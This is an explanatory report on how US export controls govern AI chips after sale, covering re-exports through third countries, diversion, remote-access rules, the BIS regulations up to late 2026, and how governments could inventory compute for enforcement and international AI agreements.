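# Tracking AI chips after export: re-exports through third countries and what governments know about where compute is

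## What counts as exporting or re-exporting an AI chip?

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run artificial-intelligence models in data centres. US companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of the advanced ones, and factories in Asia make them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of these advanced chips to China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), the aim is to preserve the US lead in chips and AI and to slow China's progress, including in military uses.

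The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. If a sale is restricted, the seller needs a licence from BIS for it. BIS regulates three kinds of movement: exports, re-exports ("reexports" in US texts) and in-country transfers. A chip can go through all three on its way to the organisation that finally runs it.

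### The hardware and how to count it

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first developed GPUs for computer games, which, like AI, need many small calculations done at once. The data-centre versions add fast memory and circuits specialised for AI, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. According to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), Nvidia typically delivers its data-centre products as modules, subsystems or whole racks, and one of its Blackwell systems joins 72 GPUs to 36 general-purpose processors. Exporters therefore usually ship a board, a server or a cabinet with many chips inside, rather than loose chips.

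Compute is the computing capacity that AI chips supply. Counting chips is a poor way to measure it, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore convert different models into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing speed. The research group Epoch AI measures speed in dense 8-bit operations per second, which means arithmetic on short numbers, not counting any speedup from skipping zeros. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to 126 H100e, so one A100 counts for a little under a third of an H100. The unit does not account for memory speed or the speed of the links between chips, although both matter for AI work and US officials have used both to decide which chips need a licence.

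### From the designer to the customer

Nvidia owns no chip factories. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea make its wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung sell it memory. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test its products. Many of Nvidia's direct customers are server makers, system integrators and distributors that sell on to others.

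The table follows an imaginary server from the design of its chips to a paying customer. Real chains can be shorter or longer.

| Stage | Where the hardware is | Who owns it | What has changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia designs the chip in California | No hardware yet | – | – |
| TSMC makes the chip from Nvidia's files | Taiwan | TSMC, then Nvidia | Only data has left the United States |
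| A server maker builds the chip into a server | Taiwan | Server maker | Owner |
| A distributor takes the server into stock | Singapore | Distributor | Country and owner |
| A reseller buys it | Singapore | Reseller | Owner |
| A cloud company installs it in its data centre | Malaysia | Cloud company | Country and owner |
| A customer in a fourth country rents time on it | Malaysia | Cloud company | Neither, but someone abroad now uses the chip |

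AI chips sold abroad normally never enter the United States. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out that US companies design most of these chips but have them made elsewhere. TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS, and Nvidia describes its whole supply chain as "mainly concentrated in Asia". Routing a Malaysian buyer's chips through California would only add cost. Nvidia is now expanding production into the United States and Latin America, so the proportion of chips that never enter the United States may change.

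### Three kinds of movement

Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, an export is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". BIS treats an exporter as a person in the United States. In the imaginary journey, the only export is the transmission of Nvidia's design files to Taiwan, which is an export of technology, not of a chip. Companies also export finished AI hardware from the United States. Aivres, the US subsidiary of the Chinese server company Inspur, has a production facility in California. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that Aivres shipped AI hardware to Chinese users in Southeast Asia.

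A re-export is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. The server's trips from Taiwan to Singapore and from Singapore to Malaysia are both re-exports, even though nobody exported it from the United States. BIS can regulate these trips because it claims authority over foreign-made AI chips that depend on certain US technology, software or equipment, wherever they are going, so most of the companies that have to comply are foreign. In its guide *What is a reexport?*, BIS warns these companies that they may need a US licence to ship goods with "a U.S. connection".

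BIS does not count a stopover as a destination. If the server maker in Taiwan sells to the Malaysian cloud company and the server only changes planes in Singapore, BIS treats the whole trip as one re-export to Malaysia. In the table, the distributor buys the server for stock, so Singapore counts as a separate destination.

An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. If the Malaysian cloud company fails and a second Malaysian company buys its servers, the sale is an in-country transfer even if the servers never move. A change of end use alone also counts, such as when the first company stops hosting medical software and starts running simulations for a weapons laboratory.

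BIS defines the end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item, which excludes freight agents and intermediaries. In the journey above, the end user is the cloud company, not the distributor or the reseller. A sale between those two inside Singapore changes the server's owner, but on the wording of the definition it is not an in-country transfer as long as both are handling the server for the same end user and purpose. A change of ownership alone does not count for chips, though it can for spacecraft. When a person in the United States transfers the ownership or control of certain satellites to a foreigner, BIS counts that as an export even if the satellite stays where it is.

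Whether an export or re-export needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination country, the end user and the end use. BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that company operates, and it reminded exporters in May 2026 that this rule still applied (BIS, 2026). The last leg of the imaginary journey, from Singapore to Malaysia, would therefore need a licence if the Malaysian cloud company belonged to a firm in Shanghai.

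### Diversion and remote access

Diversion is the movement of a chip to a place or user that the export rules do not allow. Any of the three movements can be a diversion. If the reseller in Singapore tells its supplier that the server is bound for Malaysia but sends it to Shenzhen, the diversion is an unlicensed re-export. If the Malaysian cloud company hands the server to the local branch of a Chinese firm, it is an unlicensed in-country transfer, and customs officers have no shipment to inspect. "Smuggling" usually means the first kind, where the chip physically ends up in China. Every sale along the chain creates an opportunity for diversion, as Feldgoise told Tavenner, because designers often do not deal directly with the end user.

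Remote access, the last row of the table, means that a customer in another country uses a chip over a network. The chip stays in Malaysia, so a Chinese company can train a model this way without importing any chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI described remote access as generally permitted, subject to restrictions on end use and checks against sanctions lists, and therefore left it out of its smuggling estimates.

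That description is now out of date. In November 2026, BIS announced controls on data centres that give remote access to advanced US chips, after press reports that Chinese firms were using Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Southeast Asian data centres. It also introduced licence requirements for five countries where it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from the licence requirements if they meet certain reporting duties, according to the Congressional Research Service.

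### The controls on China, by date

The rules have changed direction more than once, and a shipment that was legal in one year could be a violation in the next.

- **7 October 2022.** BIS introduced controls on advanced chips for China, defined by the chips' technical characteristics. The date is from CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*; the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, carried the rule on 13 October. Nvidia had already learned in August that its A100 and H100 would need licences.
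- **October 2023.** Nvidia had gone on selling slightly weaker chips in China. BIS widened the controls to cover them, and the Federal Register published the change on 25 October. The new licence requirements also took in more countries, among them Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and companies with Chinese headquarters or parents.
- **April 2025.** The US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip made for China under the earlier limits. The requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips). Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments.
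- **July 2025.** The government reversed itself. On 15 July Nvidia announced that it had received assurances of approval, as the law firm HSF Kramer recounts in HSF Kramer's *Chipmakers confirm new US export licensing approach consistent with US-China framework agreement*. The licences themselves followed in August. Nvidia had earned only about $60 million under them by the time of its annual report, and it writes that the Chinese government has discouraged customers from buying its data-centre products.
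- **15 January 2026.** BIS began to review applications to export the more powerful H200 to China case by case, where it had previously presumed that it would refuse. President Trump had announced the change of policy on 8 December 2025. Nvidia dates its licence for small quantities to February, and by May BIS had reportedly approved sales to ten Chinese firms.
- **November 2026.** Along with the controls on remote access, BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan of January 2025 for licensing advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would drop the plan, and never applied it.

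The H200 decision made the distinction between an export and a re-export matter in practice. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits case-by-case review to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licenses for re-exports of the same chip to China and for transfers within China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so shipping it directly from Taiwan to Shanghai would be a re-export, and BIS would almost certainly refuse a license. To qualify for case-by-case review, Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States and export them from there.

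Chips that take the detour through the United States must meet several conditions. An independent US-headquartered laboratory must test a sample from each shipment and confirm that the chips perform as the exporter declared. Total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received for domestic use. The applicant must also list any "remote end users" who are located in China or seven other countries, or whose parent company is, so BIS does ask about remote users in this case. The chips also incur a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States. The Congressional Research Service observes that the route through US territory let the administration collect that money, and separately notes that the Constitution prohibits federal taxes on exports.

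The easier review also applies only to chips sent to China. A Chinese company may apply under the new policy to receive H200s in Shanghai, but if it wants the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial.

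## Why do governments want to know where AI chips are?

Governments have at least five reasons for wanting to know where AI chips are, and each requires different information. An export-control officer may need to find one particular server, while an intelligence analyst can work with an estimate of a country's total that is off by 10%.

| Purpose | What officials need to know | If they miss some chips |
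| --- | --- | --- |
| Enforcing an export ban | Where each chip should be, where it is, and who its end user is | The missing chips may be the diverted ones |
| Deciding how many chips another country may buy | A running total of deliveries, by country and by the owner's parent company | The buyer exceeds its allowance |
| Estimating what a rival can train or run | Total compute by country or company | Little changes, if the share is small |
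| Knowing what is on one's own territory | Sites, owners, operators and large customers | The state learns of a problem late |
| Checking an international agreement on AI | All existing chips above some limit, all new ones, and what they are doing | A hidden cluster could break the agreement |

### Enforcing a ban and rationing sales

The US government's most immediate reason is its ban on chip sales to China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the training compute China acquired in 2024. That range is too wide for officials to tell how much smuggling weakens the ban. CNAS suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip.

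Such notices would tell BIS where a chip ought to be, but someone would still have to check whether it is there. In September 2026, Feldgoise and two colleagues at Georgetown recommended in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* that a single body know the intended location of each chip, even after several resales. They expect location data to give inspectors leads to follow up. Because the wrong customer could be using a chip that is in the right place, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) treat checks on location, end user and end use as separate tasks in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. US authorities have put tracking devices inside the servers in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025).

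BIS cannot apply its cap on H200 shipments to China without adding up deliveries. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required similar counts for much of the world, because it sorted countries into three tiers. According to the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, a 2025 collection of US policy proposals, a government without good information has to impose a blanket ban on every country suspected of helping smugglers, which costs US companies sales and pushes buyers towards foreign suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments could relax some country-wide bans if they could check how exported chips are used. A buyer in the Gulf, for example, might then get more chips by accepting more scrutiny.

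The US government also wants to promote AI exports. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited industry groups to propose "full-stack" AI packages for export. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a dual-track policy in which Washington reviews chip sales more tightly while spreading US technology and security standards abroad.

### Watching rivals and one's own territory

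Chip totals also give a government some idea of what its rivals can do. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that governments estimate other states' AI capabilities from their computing infrastructure, partly with satellite images of data centres. They warn that most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware, so an image of one is weak evidence of AI capability. They also cite the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile numbers created political pressure for a larger US arsenal. Better chip counts could prevent a similar mistake, although Sastry and colleagues accept that openness could sometimes intensify a race.

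Governments also want to know about AI hardware in their own countries. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies with large computing clusters to report their existence, location and total computing power to the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues point out that records of who uses large clusters could help a regulator find and shut down a harmful system quickly, or assess AI's environmental impact. Countries that chips pass through also have their own laws to enforce. Singapore, for example, charged three men with fraud in a case involving servers worth $390 million.

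A host state may also object to others knowing where its chips are. According to CSIS, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over claims that the H20 chip could reveal its location or let someone disable it remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had a back door.

### What a chip count tells an analyst

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its internal values over an enormous number of calculations. The total number of calculations is the model's training compute, and an analyst who knows how many chips someone has can estimate how much they could supply:

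training compute = number of chips × operations per second × share of time usefully employed × seconds

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100e, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. It keeps them usefully employed 40 percent of the time and trains for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

The figure of 10^15 is roughly an H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. The chip is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the same cluster could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations at that precision.

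Among the models of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest published estimate of training compute, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, according to a December 2026 note by the data publisher Our World in Data. At 16-bit speed, the imaginary cluster would need about nine months to perform that many operations. It would need nearly five months for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10^26.

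Some leading models took far less computation to train. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations each, and many took considerably fewer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) and noted that it covered models that had advanced the frontier. The imaginary cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under a month. So an analyst who finds that one company has 100,000 H100e can reasonably conclude that it has enough hardware to train a model on the scale of many leading ones.

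Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that when a developer does not publish its training compute, Epoch AI often calculates it from the hardware and how long it ran. The comparison is therefore not fully independent, because some published figures come from much the same multiplication. About half of the notable models have no figure at all, including many of the newest leading ones.

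### What the count leaves out

The 40 percent in the calculation is an assumption, and halving it halves the result. Large cloud companies rarely have all their purchased chips running at once, according to CSIS, so even an accurate inventory overstates how many are in use.

It is also hard to tell how many of the chips are used for training. Developers use chips for experiments and for inference (running finished models for customers), and many chips belong to companies that do not develop leading models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Treating all of a country's chips as one training cluster would therefore greatly overstate how much training its developers do today, though it might give a fair upper limit if the government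 were willing to commandeer every chip.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five large developers use for research, training and inference. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the company's own figures for how it allocates compute. Governments cannot work out these figures from chip counts, so they depend on what developers disclose.

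H100e can be a misleading unit for inference. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that raw computing speed grew 2.6-fold, while the capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold. An analyst who looked only at H100e would have missed much of the increase in how many agents the world could run.

It is even harder to find out what a chip is used for than where it is. As CSIS puts it, a chip in Singapore might serve a US university or a Chinese military contractor, and its location would be the same in both cases. The chip receives only a stream of very basic instructions, which reveal little about their purpose. A cloud company knows somewhat more, because it bills customers by the hour for each chip and can see who has bought enough time for a large training run. Sastry and colleagues add that clusters running models for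 customers need constant internet traffic, while clusters used for training usually read data stored on site. An inspector might be able to use this difference to tell training from inference, but would still not know what the model was for.

Two developers can also get very different results from the same number of operations. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' improved training methods.

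Anthropic and OpenAI have recently discussed pretraining loss, a measure that captures such improvements. It shows how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. In response to OpenAI's figures, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss describes the model rather than the machines, and an outsider cannot calculate it from a list of chips. It also leaves out whatever the model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning.

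### How trackable is compute?

All of these uses assume that governments can keep track of chips. Sastry and colleagues argued early on that they can, and gave four reasons. Large-scale AI is detectable, because it takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning their holders can stop others from using them. Their computing power is easy to measure, and very few companies make them. Data and algorithms are much harder to control, since anyone who has a copy can make another.

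Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison had taken nearly the opposite view in 2023. They wrote that nuclear weapons were physical objects that inspectors could count, whereas "the essence of artificial intelligence is conceptual". Later work shows which parts of each view are right.

The argument that AI chips can be tracked because few companies make them has held up best. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point to the dominance of TSMC and the three memory makers, and to ASML as the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. They conclude that governments could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. They do not expect anyone to build a secret factory for frontier chips in the coming years.

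Governments have less power to deny people the use of AI chips than the term "excludability" suggests. The data centre's operator controls who can use the chips, so a government can exclude users only through the operator.

Counting chips is also harder in practice than in principle. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but have identified the facilities that house only 15 percent. The search covered only large facilities, so a more thorough one would locate more chips. Export controls do not provide the missing information by themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume someone can check users after a sale, detect diversion and prevent remote access, but provide no means of doing so.

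Larger data centres are easier to detect. One with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100e fit in a 12-metre container. One program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection threshold of 10,000 H100e rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the threshold also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the data centre.

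The effect of falling costs is, I think, the most serious problem for the premise.

Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to keep reducing the compute that a dangerous capability requires, and newer chips to fit that compute into smaller buildings. A cluster of 10,000 H100e is about the smallest that satellites reliably reveal. In roughly 290 days at 40 percent utilisation, it could perform 10^26 operations, which is more than most of the 2026 Claude models took.

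Within hours of Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN (2026) raised this worry in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" of the Claude models need not include the largest, and guessed that matching one of the largest would still take at least 10^26 operations. Neither had access to Anthropic's figures. A hidden developer would also need comparable data and training methods, and extra compute for experiments.

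Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so chip counts should remain a fair guide to who can carry out the largest training runs. But they are becoming less useful for judging who can reach a fixed level of capability, which matters more to a government worried about one particular danger.

### A starting inventory for an international agreement

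States may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot tell whether others are doing the same. Harack and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether the parties can check compliance. Several groups have proposed starting verification with the chips. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which owners would register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator, and every sale would require an update.

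The most demanding plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. To prevent its premature creation, the paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would find existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use. Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, and those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a monitored site.

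Sixteen H100e would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, but about 320 could do it in 90 days, and a cluster of 320 is far too small for satellites to pick out. Other proposals set the limit as high as 10^27 operations, which would take about 320,000 H100e over the same 90 days. An inventory for the higher limit could miss many small sites and still be adequate, provided that nobody linked them together, but an inventory for the 10^24 limit would have to be nearly complete.

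States would declare their existing chips when they joined the coalition, which would put most of those chips in the inventory. To find the rest, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity data, short-notice inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence work. If the coalition also tracked every new chip, it would mainly have to search for hidden chips once, at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips might be unaccounted for today, and they think finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as limits get lower.

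An incomplete inventory of AI chips could still be useful. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that checks on declared chips cannot rule out work in small secret data centres. But it argues that, under most plausible agreements, the declared chips would include those in all the largest data centres, so a violator could not use a forbidden method there.

Knowing where the chips are would only partly show whether they are being used within the rules. Baker and colleagues divide verification into showing that declared uses comply with the rules and showing that no undeclared uses exist. An inventory helps mostly with undeclared uses. For declared uses, the researchers suggest security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic or power consumption, and interviews with staff. They say many of the technical tools do not yet exist or have not been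 seriously tested.

Export control records could be a starting point for such an inventory, and Avellar and Grunewald note that their methods might help monitor future agreements. But China would probably not accept a list that only the US government could check, and it would have to declare its domestically made chips, which US export records do not cover. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two governments would verify each other's declarations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

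## How far does US law follow a chip after it is sold?

The US Export Administration Regulations apply to an advanced AI chip wherever it is and however often it has changed hands, so a Malaysian company that buys a second-hand server from another Malaysian company may need permission from the US government. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will usually learn of such a sale only if somebody reports it.

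### Why a chip made in Taiwan falls under US law

BIS bases its claim on the foreign direct product rule. A "direct product" is something that a manufacturer makes directly from a particular technology, or with equipment that came from it. BIS has several versions of the rule, and the one for advanced computing has three tests:

1. The product is an advanced chip, or hardware that contains one.
2. Certain US technology or software went directly into making it, or into an essential machine in the plant that made it.
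3. It is going to a destination that the rule covers.

An Nvidia chip made by TSMC easily meets the second test, because Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and TSMC's production lines include American machines. Other makers of advanced chips would struggle to avoid the rule, since they buy equipment from the same few companies.

The third test mattered more before 2025, when the rule covered only shipments to certain countries and to companies with headquarters or parents in China and other places under a US arms embargo. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended that coverage to the whole world. BIS scrapped most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide reach, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

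A chip that meets all three tests is subject to US regulations, but it does not necessarily need a licence. To find out whether it does, the seller starts with the chip's classification. BIS puts advanced chips under the code 3A090, and computers and circuit boards containing them under 4A090. Some servers fall under other codes because they also encrypt data, and BIS adds a "z" to those codes to show that the chip controls still apply.

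The main measure for 3A090 is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its total processing performance (TPP) is that figure multiplied by the bit length, 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the strictest part of 3A090. The older A100, at 4,992, is just above that threshold. Since October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also limited performance per square millimetre of silicon, so that designers cannot avoid the TPP limit by splitting one large chip into several small ones. Nvidia's H20, with a TPP of about 2,370, fell below both limits, so BIS imposed a separate licence requirement on it in April 2025.

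The regulations also forbid anyone to buy, sell, finance, move, service or use a controlled item if they know that a violation has already occurred in connection with it. On paper, a repair shop in Shenzhen that services an H100 it knows was smuggled is breaking US law.

Enforcing this abroad is harder. If a foreign company has no staff or assets in the United States, BIS's main sanction is to put it on the Entity List, which cuts it off from US goods and many foreign goods made with US technology. TSMC or a large distributor would lose a great deal if listed, but a trading company set up to move one consignment would lose almost nothing, and its owners could start another.

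### The plan to license chips worldwide

In the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence, or an exception from one, to send advanced chips almost anywhere. It also introduced the first export controls on model weights (the numbers an AI model learns in training), which covered some of the most capable unpublished models.

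The first of the rule's three tiers contained the United States and 18 close allies, whose companies could buy chips more or less freely. Most countries, including India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland and Switzerland, were in the second tier. The third contained China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes, and BIS would refuse nearly all exports to them.

BIS capped each middle-tier country at a total of 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year would not have counted towards the cap. Large operators that accepted security requirements and reported regularly could have exceeded the cap by becoming validated end users, which are companies that BIS approves in advance. An approved US cloud company could have put up to 7 percent of its AI compute in any one middle-tier country.

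Under the rule, BIS would have needed to keep a running total of chips for well over a hundred countries, and separate totals for individual buyers. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to the trade-law note *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so it never had to keep the totals. Morrison Foerster attribute the decision to protests from industry and from US partners and allies. BIS itself said that the rule would burden US companies and harm relations with the countries it had put in the second tier.

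On the same day, BIS issued guidance warning companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate US rules. It said that supplying US chips to train models for Chinese companies could violate them too, if the seller knew of a military or weapons use. BIS also listed signs of diversion, such as a data centre that could not show it had the power and cooling to run the chips it was ordering.

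But the announcement did not repeal the Diffusion Rule. Its text stayed in the regulations for 18 months, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

### What needs a licence at the end of 2026

BIS ended most of that uncertainty with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule applies at once while the agency collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of BIS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

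The new rule drops the three tiers and the country caps. It restores the earlier licence requirements for China and a long list of other countries. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to that list, but exempts US-owned buyers in those five countries if the seller reports the transaction.

The table applies these rules to a server full of H200s, assuming that no other restriction on the user or use applies.

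| Movement of the server | Licence needed? |
| --- | --- |
| Taiwan to a Japanese-owned company in Japan | No |
| Taiwan to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan | Yes |
| Taiwan to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
| Taiwan to a US company's subsidiary in Malaysia | No, but the seller must report it |
| One Malaysian-owned company to another, in the same building | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
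| Taiwan to a local company in the United Arab Emirates | Yes |
| Taiwan directly to China | Yes, and BIS presumes that it will refuse the re-export |
| United States to China | Yes, but BIS decides case by case |

The second row shows the effect of the parent-company test. Until 19 November, a local buyer in the five added countries could receive the chips without the seller getting permission, unless there was a problem with the buyer. Now the seller must get permission unless the buyer is American. This matters for tracking because BIS normally received no application for a sale between two Malaysian-owned companies before the change.

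A licence exception lets a company ship without applying for a licence if it meets fixed conditions. The most important surviving exception is Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which covers companies outside the embargoed countries that develop, produce or store the hardware and do not run AI on it. Without it, ordinary production steps, such as sending chips to Malaysia for packaging, could each need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) created another exception for some less powerful chips, which requires a seller to notify the bureau before shipping to China and wait to see whether it objects.

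The November rule also covers changes in how a buyer uses its chips. A data centre needs a licence if it starts to provide more than 12 million TPP, the computing power of about 760 H100s, to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent, even if the original purchase was legal. Morrison Foerster note that this applies whether or not the current holder took part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made computer does not avoid the rule, because BIS does not apply its usual allowance for foreign products with little US content.

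For exporters and re-exporters, these duties depend on "knowledge" that the chips are going to a forbidden use. BIS defines knowledge broadly, to include being aware of a high probability or deliberately not asking. But a reseller that asks sensible questions and gets convincing lies has probably not broken the rule.

### Finding the real customer and the real owner

The controls can fail before a chip leaves the factory if its maker does not know who it is for. TSMC made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese company, and they turned out to be parts of Huawei's Ascend 910B. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote in August 2026 that Huawei had obtained millions of chips this way.

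The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to the Sophgo case in January 2025 with a rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Factories must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless BIS has approved the designer or the evidence shows that the chip falls below the limits. When BIS stopped enforcing the separate Diffusion Rule that May, people began to doubt whether it was enforcing this one. In his letter, Moolenaar asked the government to enforce it. The November 2026 rule narrows the ways a factory can overcome the presumption, which would make little sense if BIS no longer considered the 2025 rule to be in force.

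Ownership causes a similar problem with the Entity List. A listed company can set up a subsidiary under a new name, and until September 2025 the subsidiary was not automatically on the list. BIS then issued what exporters call the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any company in which listed companies together hold at least 50 percent, directly or through other firms. An exporter would have to trace a buyer's shareholders before selling to it.

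The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it on 10 November 2025 for one year, as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. The rule will come back into force then unless BIS extends the suspension again.

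Suspending the affiliates rule matters less for the most advanced chips, because the parent-company test already requires a Chinese-owned subsidiary to have a licence for them. The rule would matter more for hardware below the 3A090 limits, and for firms that listed companies own through parents outside China. It would also affect how BIS reviews applications, since listed companies usually face a presumption of refusal.

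### What BIS finds out, and how

A licence application gives BIS its most complete information about a sale before it happens. The applicant must name the buyer, any intermediaries and the end user, and state the quantity, value and intended use. The State, Defense and Energy departments can also review the application. BIS can then attach conditions to the licence, such as requiring the exporter to report each delivery or barring the buyer from reselling without permission. The November rule should therefore give BIS far more information about Southeast Asia, although the first applications will cover only new movements. They will not include chips already in Malaysia on 19 November unless someone moves or sells them, or puts them to a use that needs a licence.

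Exporters also file a declaration for most controlled goods that leave the United States, but nobody files one for a server shipped from Taiwan to Singapore. The foreign seller must keep its own records for five years and produce them if BIS asks, but BIS can only ask sellers it knows about. The reports on sales to US-owned buyers in the five added countries will fill part of this gap.

BIS gets more detail from the validated end-user programme for data centres, which it introduced in autumn 2024 for countries where chips need a licence. An operator that passes one thorough review can receive chips without a separate licence for each order. In return, it tells BIS who owns it, where its facilities are, who its customers are and how it protects the hardware. It also reports regularly and lets US officials inspect the site. The Diffusion Rule would have expanded this into a worldwide system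 with separate limits for US and allied companies and for others, but BIS never implemented that version. Because the programme is voluntary, operators with more to hide are less likely to apply.

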